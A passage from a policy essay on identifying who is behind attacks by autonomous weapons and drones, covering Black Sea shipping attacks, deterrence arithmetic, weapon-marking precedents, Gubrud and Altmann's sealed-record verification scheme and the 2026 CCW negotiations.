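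Attacks on shipping are the most widely reported. In December 2025 someone attacked the tanker *Midvolga-2*, and Ukraine denied involvement. Most attacks on Russia-linked ships over the previous year had also gone unattributed, according to Insurance Journal's *Yet Another Russia-Linked Tanker Gets Attacked in the Black Sea* (2025). Unattributed attacks vary widely in how much doubt there is about the attacker. RUSI, a British defence think tank, counted at least seven unexplained blasts on Russia-linked tankers in 2025. Nobody claimed them, but the targets and methods pointed to Ukraine, which made little effort to deny it. A dataset could therefore list the attacker as Ukraine or as unknown, depending on how much evidence it requires.

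Sources disagree on the number of attacks. The NATO official who spoke to Cook said that Russia and Ukraine had attacked 442 commercial vessels in the Black Sea between January and early November 2026. *Gra w statki* (2026), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives a figure of 420 to 460 for July to mid-November alone, almost four times the figure for the first half of the year. That implies a total of more than 500. The periods differ slightly, and the two sources may define an attack differently. Neither reports how many of the attacks had a confirmed perpetrator.

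Whether a drone attack counts as attributed depends on how precise the answer has to be. *Russia’s shadow fleet presents sustained hybrid war threat at sea*, from ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, links drone flights over European military sites and airports to the shadow fleet, the ageing tankers used to export Russian oil despite sanctions. ACLED has little doubt about Russia's general role, but it calls attribution "the central problem" at the level of the individual vessel. A government can impose sanctions on Russia without knowing which tanker launched a drone, but it needs to identify the tanker to board the right one.

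Lists of attacks also have a bias that better record-keeping cannot remove, because they omit the most successful covert attacks, which victims take for accidents. Auvere may be the opposite case, an accident that a hurried compiler would list as an unsolved attack.

### Does anonymity pay?

The IEEE committee argued that weapons without a clear owner give states and armed groups an incentive to use force. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that an attacker is deterred when

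*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *L* is the penalty that follows and *G* is the gain from the attack. Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty 50. A 50% chance of identification makes the expected penalty 25, which deters the attack. At 10% the expected penalty is only 5, and the attack pays.

In this example, the attacker breaks even when the chance of identification is 20%, the gain divided by the penalty. Concealment changes the decision only if it lowers that chance from above 20% to below it. A weapon that cuts the chance from 90% to 40% lowers the expected penalty from 45 to 20, but that is still twice the gain, so attacking remains a loss. The IEEE argument therefore holds only if AWS are so much harder to trace that attackers who would have held back decide to go ahead.

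Repeated attacks tend to expose the attacker. The Black Sea attacks, for example, led to the patrols that photographed a drone. If each attack carries an independent 10% chance of identification, the victim has about a 52% chance of identifying the attacker in at least one of seven. But seven attacks also bring a gain of 70. If the attacker incurs the penalty of 50 only once, however many attacks are traced, the expected penalty is about 26 and the campaign is still worthwhile. To deter it, the victim has to make the penalty grow with the number of attacks.

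The formula also assumes that the victim will punish any attacker it identifies. If *r* is the chance that it does, the expected penalty becomes *p* × *r* × *L*. An attacker who is certain to be identified but has only a 10% chance of being punished faces the same expected penalty of 5 as one with a 90% chance of staying anonymous. *Russia's power play and weaponisation of dependencies in the Black Sea*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that governments have few opportunities to retaliate against hostile acts short of war, even when they can attribute them.

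Events in the Black Sea fit that account better than the IEEE's. Russia wanted to restrict trade through Ukrainian ports, according to Lister and Kourdi's *Russian drone attacks turn the Black Sea into the world's deadliest waterway* (2026). Frightening shipowners serves that purpose whether or not anyone proves who sent the drones. Before the *Contship Jet* identification, NATO had sent radars, drones and patrol aircraft. Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey had agreed to share more intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *'The logic points in that direction'* (2026). Those steps raise the chance of identification much more than the penalty. Nine days after NATO's identification became public, Russia began its first large-scale attacks on ships inside Romanian territorial waters, according to OSW's *Rocking the boat* (2026). Nine days is a short time to judge deterrence, but the loss of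 anonymity did not stop the campaign.

Cormac and Aldrich described this pattern in *Grey is the new black*, a 2018 article on covert action. Governments have traditionally defined covert action by "plausible deniability", the sponsor's ability to credibly disown what it did. Cormac and Aldrich argue that the sponsor's role was often an open secret even during the Cold War, and that leaders now make use of "implausible deniability". They prefer to define covert action as interference that the sponsor does not acknowledge. Silence can be useful even when it fools nobody, because an open admission would put the victim under pressure at home to retaliate, making a confrontation harder to avoid. The ambiguity can also intimidate other potential targets.

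Iran named Israel within hours of Fakhrizadeh's killing, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Iran launched no open military attack on Israel in reply. The killing still had a drawback for Israel, because within days Iran's parliament passed a law ordering higher uranium enrichment. Identification led to a clearer penalty in the Leipzig case. Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, and the European Union began preparing further sanctions. If Germany is right that Russia was responsible, Russia incurred that penalty for almost no gain, because the bomb failed. Whether the response will deter another attempt depends on how much Russia valued the target and the consulate, which outsiders can only guess.

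Some attackers would lose by staying anonymous. A government or armed group that wants concessions has to let its victim know who is demanding them, and one that wants recruits, allies or better morale at home needs the credit. The Houthis claimed the 2019 attack on Abqaiq even though UN investigators doubted that they had carried it out. Ukraine had little to lose by admitting its June 2025 raid, because Russia was already attacking it with most of what it had, and the raid showed that no Russian bomber base was safe. Ukraine has also varied its approach. On 28 November 2025, the SBU openly claimed sea-drone strikes on tankers in the Black Sea. RUSI noted that this followed a year of unclaimed explosions. Four days later, Kyiv denied hitting the *Midvolga-2*. A plausible reason is that attacks on some ships risk offending neutral states more than attacks on others.

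Autonomy could lower an attacker's chance of being identified in cases like Leipzig, where some of the best evidence came from equipment used to fly the drone. It could also reduce the penalty, since the victim would have fewer agents to arrest and try. But autonomy would probably have made little difference to the *Contship Jet* investigation, because the evidence came from the sea drones' design, a passing aircraft and secret intelligence.

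## Could weapons be made to identify who deployed them?

Governments already require identifying marks on mines, aircraft and guns, so the IEEE committee's call for marks on autonomous weapons had precedents. Most of those rules do not cover attack drones.

### Marks on mines, aircraft and guns

The closest precedent is the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments also discuss AWS. The protocol covers landmines, booby traps and similar devices. Every mine made since it took effect must show its country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. These marks identify where a mine came from but not who laid it. For that, the protocol requires each side to record where it lays mines, keep the records during the war and share them once the fighting stops.

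The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle comes close. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a truck arguably fits that definition, but one that flies to its target does not. If a drone scatters mines, the protocol requires marks only on the mines. The protocol also excludes anti-ship mines at sea, like the one in the *Oil Platforms* case.

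Military aircraft have long carried national markings by custom. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923, a draft that never became a treaty, called for an external mark as large as practicable, visible from above, below and each side, and impossible to alter in flight. A 2009 manual by experts convened at Harvard includes national markings in its definition of a military aircraft, with or without a crew on board. Under the manual, only military aircraft may carry out attacks, so a large reusable drone that fires missiles needs these markings. But the manual classes missiles as weapons rather than aircraft, and a drone that explodes on its target has features of both, so a government can plausibly call it a munition and leave it unmarked.

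The rules for guns come closest to identifying a user. Under the UN Firearms Protocol of 2001, a gun must carry its maker's name, the place of manufacture and a serial number, and an importing country must add its own mark. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005, which is not legally binding, extends marking to the small arms of armed forces and asks states to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years. Investigators send the marks to the country that made or last imported the gun, and officials there look up the buyer. The import mark saves investigators several steps and shows that a weapon can be marked again when it changes hands.

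But the Firearms Protocol exempts transfers between states, and the tracing instrument covers only portable weapons that fire a projectile. So a rifle bolted to a drone still needs identifying marks, but a drone packed with explosives does not.

### Broadcasting an identity

Civil drones increasingly identify themselves by radio. Under the US Remote ID rule, most registered drones must broadcast an identifying number, their position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the control station, on frequencies that an ordinary phone can receive. An older drone may carry an add-on module that reports its take-off point instead of the operator's position. The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name, but the authorities can use the number to find the owner in a register. In the European Union the signal includes the operator's own registration number, so it comes closer to identifying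 who deployed the drone.

The US rule exempts recreational drones of 250 grams or less and flights in certain approved areas. Neither system applies to military drones. Armed forces would refuse to take part anyway, because the signal would show an enemy where the drone and its pilot are. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister complained that Russian forces were using AeroScope, a receiver that picks up a similar signal from drones made by the Chinese company DJI.

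Saboteurs would not broadcast their identity, but Remote ID can still help in peacetime because a drone that transmits no ID near an airport stands out when lawful drones broadcast theirs. In war, a better option might be a tag that transmits nothing in flight and can be read only by investigators who recover the drone. Military aircraft already use coded signals that identify them only to their own side.

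### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to identify attacks without broadcasting anything. They were trying to enforce a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled ones. Since switching a drone from one to the other could be as simple as changing its software, no inspector could prove that it had no hidden autonomous mode. They therefore suggested checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it. The procedure, which Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated with some changes, works as follows:

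1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon keeps its own record of the shot. The state that owns the weapon holds all of this.
2. A "glass box" at the control station, so called because its hardware and software are public, turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing any part of the record changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box stores the hash with the time of the command to attack. Together they form a *use-of-force identifier*.
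3. The control station sends the identifier to another glass box on the weapon, which has logged the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. An international inspectorate periodically collects the codes and time stamps, either on site or over a secure channel.
5. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the inspectorate may ask for the full record of an attack. It computes the hash again and compares the two codes.

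Suppose the console stamps the command at 10:15:02.4 and the weapon stamps the shot at 10:15:03.1. The command came 0.7 seconds before the shot, as it should. If the weapon's stamp were 10:15:01.9, the weapon would have fired before anyone at that console told it to. This comparison works only if the two clocks are synchronized.

Suppose the record is just the letter "b", which a computer stores as 01100010. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns it into a code beginning 3e23e816. If someone later changes the last bit from 0 to 1, the letter becomes "c" and the code begins 2e7d2c03. The inspectors hold the original code, so they would know that someone had altered the record. The same test works when the record is hours of video.

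A matching code shows that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but a state could have sealed a staged video. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. Altmann adds that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

A drone that destroys itself would also destroy its glass box. In Altmann's variant for such weapons, the drone sends its data to the control station immediately before it attacks, and the station computes and stores both codes. This requires a working radio link almost until impact, which jamming may prevent. The victim would also find no identifier in the wreckage.

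Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, and notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. The extra cost is probably negligible for large drones, but a secure recorder would be a much bigger burden for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

The scheme assumes that the state that owns the weapon is known, has registered it and will cooperate. If investigators recovered a readable glass box from a registered weapon, the inspectorate could probably match its identifier to a control station, and so to a deployer. It could not do this for an unregistered weapon, because there would be no entry to match.

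The scheme could do more for a wrongly accused state. Gubrud and Altmann list refuting false allegations among its benefits, though they mean allegations of breaking the ban rather than of launching an anonymous attack. A government accused of a drone strike could open its sealed records to show what its registered drones were doing at the time. The records could answer a charge about a particular registered drone, but they could not rule out an attack with a secret one. Altmann suggests that states could start using the scheme before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

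### Would a covert attacker carry a mark?

Anyone planning a covert attack can leave the marks off. No design prevents this, so the best response is to make the absence of a mark an offence in itself. A 1991 convention, agreed after the Lockerbie airliner bombing, did something similar for plastic explosives. It requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical and states to prohibit the manufacture and movement of unmarked explosives. Under a comparable rule for AWS, customs officers could seize a container of unmarked weapons without proving what anyone meant to do with them. The rule would help much less after an attack, since an unmarked wreck would show that somebody had broken the rule but not who. Governments may also set weaker requirements for their own forces. The 1991 convention gave armed forces and police 15 years to dispose of most unmarked stocks, but gave everyone else only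 three years.

A false mark could be worse than none because it might lead investigators to blame an innocent country. Stamped numbers are easy to copy. A chip that signs messages with a secret cryptographic key is much harder to imitate, but a captured weapon would still carry its original owner's key. Owners could report lost weapons to a register, and a report filed months before an attack would be fairly persuasive, unlike one filed the morning after. However, a government that planned far enough ahead could report a theft that never happened.

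Many marks would not survive an explosion like the one at the Auvere power plant. Manufacturers could repeat the mark on parts that tend to survive, such as the engine block, and hide some of the copies, as carmakers do with vehicle identification numbers. They could also mix coded particles into the explosive, which Switzerland has long required for civil explosives. Hidden marks would work better against militias and black-market buyers than against the government whose factory added them.

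Even a legible mark may identify only the manufacturer. Supplier records and marks added at each transfer, like those on imported guns, would help investigators trace later owners. A stricter design might prevent the weapon from arming until each new owner had entered its own key. But a government that secretly arms a proxy has no reason to record the transfer, so investigators could trace the weapon only to its last declared owner. That owner would at least have to explain how the weapon left its possession, and a weak explanation might justify sanctions even if it were not enough for legal attribution.

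Improvised drones are the hardest case, because a drone built from hobby parts may never be registered. Sellers could record who buys specialised components, such as thermal cameras and processors that can run target-recognition software, but these have many civilian customers. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. Their argument is convincing for a swarm designed to sink warships, but much less so for a single small drone running copied software.

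### What governments have agreed

Governments have been negotiating other aspects of AWS. From 2024 to 2026, a CCW group of governmental experts worked on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 did not require states to mark weapons, make them traceable or keep records of attacks. States would have had to operate AWS under a responsible chain of command and have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. Such duties help with the responsibility gap, but a state can begin an internal investigation only if it knows the weapon was its own.

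The draft also had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer AWS that could not comply with the laws of war. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed it in the final week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might water down existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk of weapons being transferred or diverted. A tracing rule would fit most naturally in a provision on that risk.

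According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the adopted report and listed its main subjects as a definition, the laws of war, human control, risk reduction and accountability. He did not mention marks or attack records.

The adopted definition would affect any later marking rule. It covers systems *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch said in another United Nations transcript that a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. A marking rule based on this definition would therefore cover a drone with an autonomous mode even if no one had used that mode. But Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition may also include a loose network of sensors, computers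 and weapons whose roles change during an operation. It is unclear which parts of such a network would need the mark, or whose name the mark should carry if several countries supplied the parts.

The CCW's review conference considered the report in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement.

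Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had said before the conference that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Most said so before the last-minute cuts to the text, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the final version a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

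Supporters of binding rules argue that the laws of war impose duties on states and people but not on machines, which leaves gaps in accountability, In den Bosch told Reuters (bdnews24, 2026). Austria warned that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law, and that the technology was advancing too quickly for more open-ended discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a binding treaty. It stressed adding to the text a ban on autonomous weapon systems that target people and a rule limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

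Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. Russia told the conference's preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, said the experts' work should not become the basis of a binding treaty and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

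None of these is an objection to marking weapons in principle. Gubrud and Altmann's glass box would not reveal a weapon's source code, although governments might well resist the inspections that go with it. Requiring a serial number and country of origin would be much less demanding for governments, and the United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye have accepted that requirement for mines.
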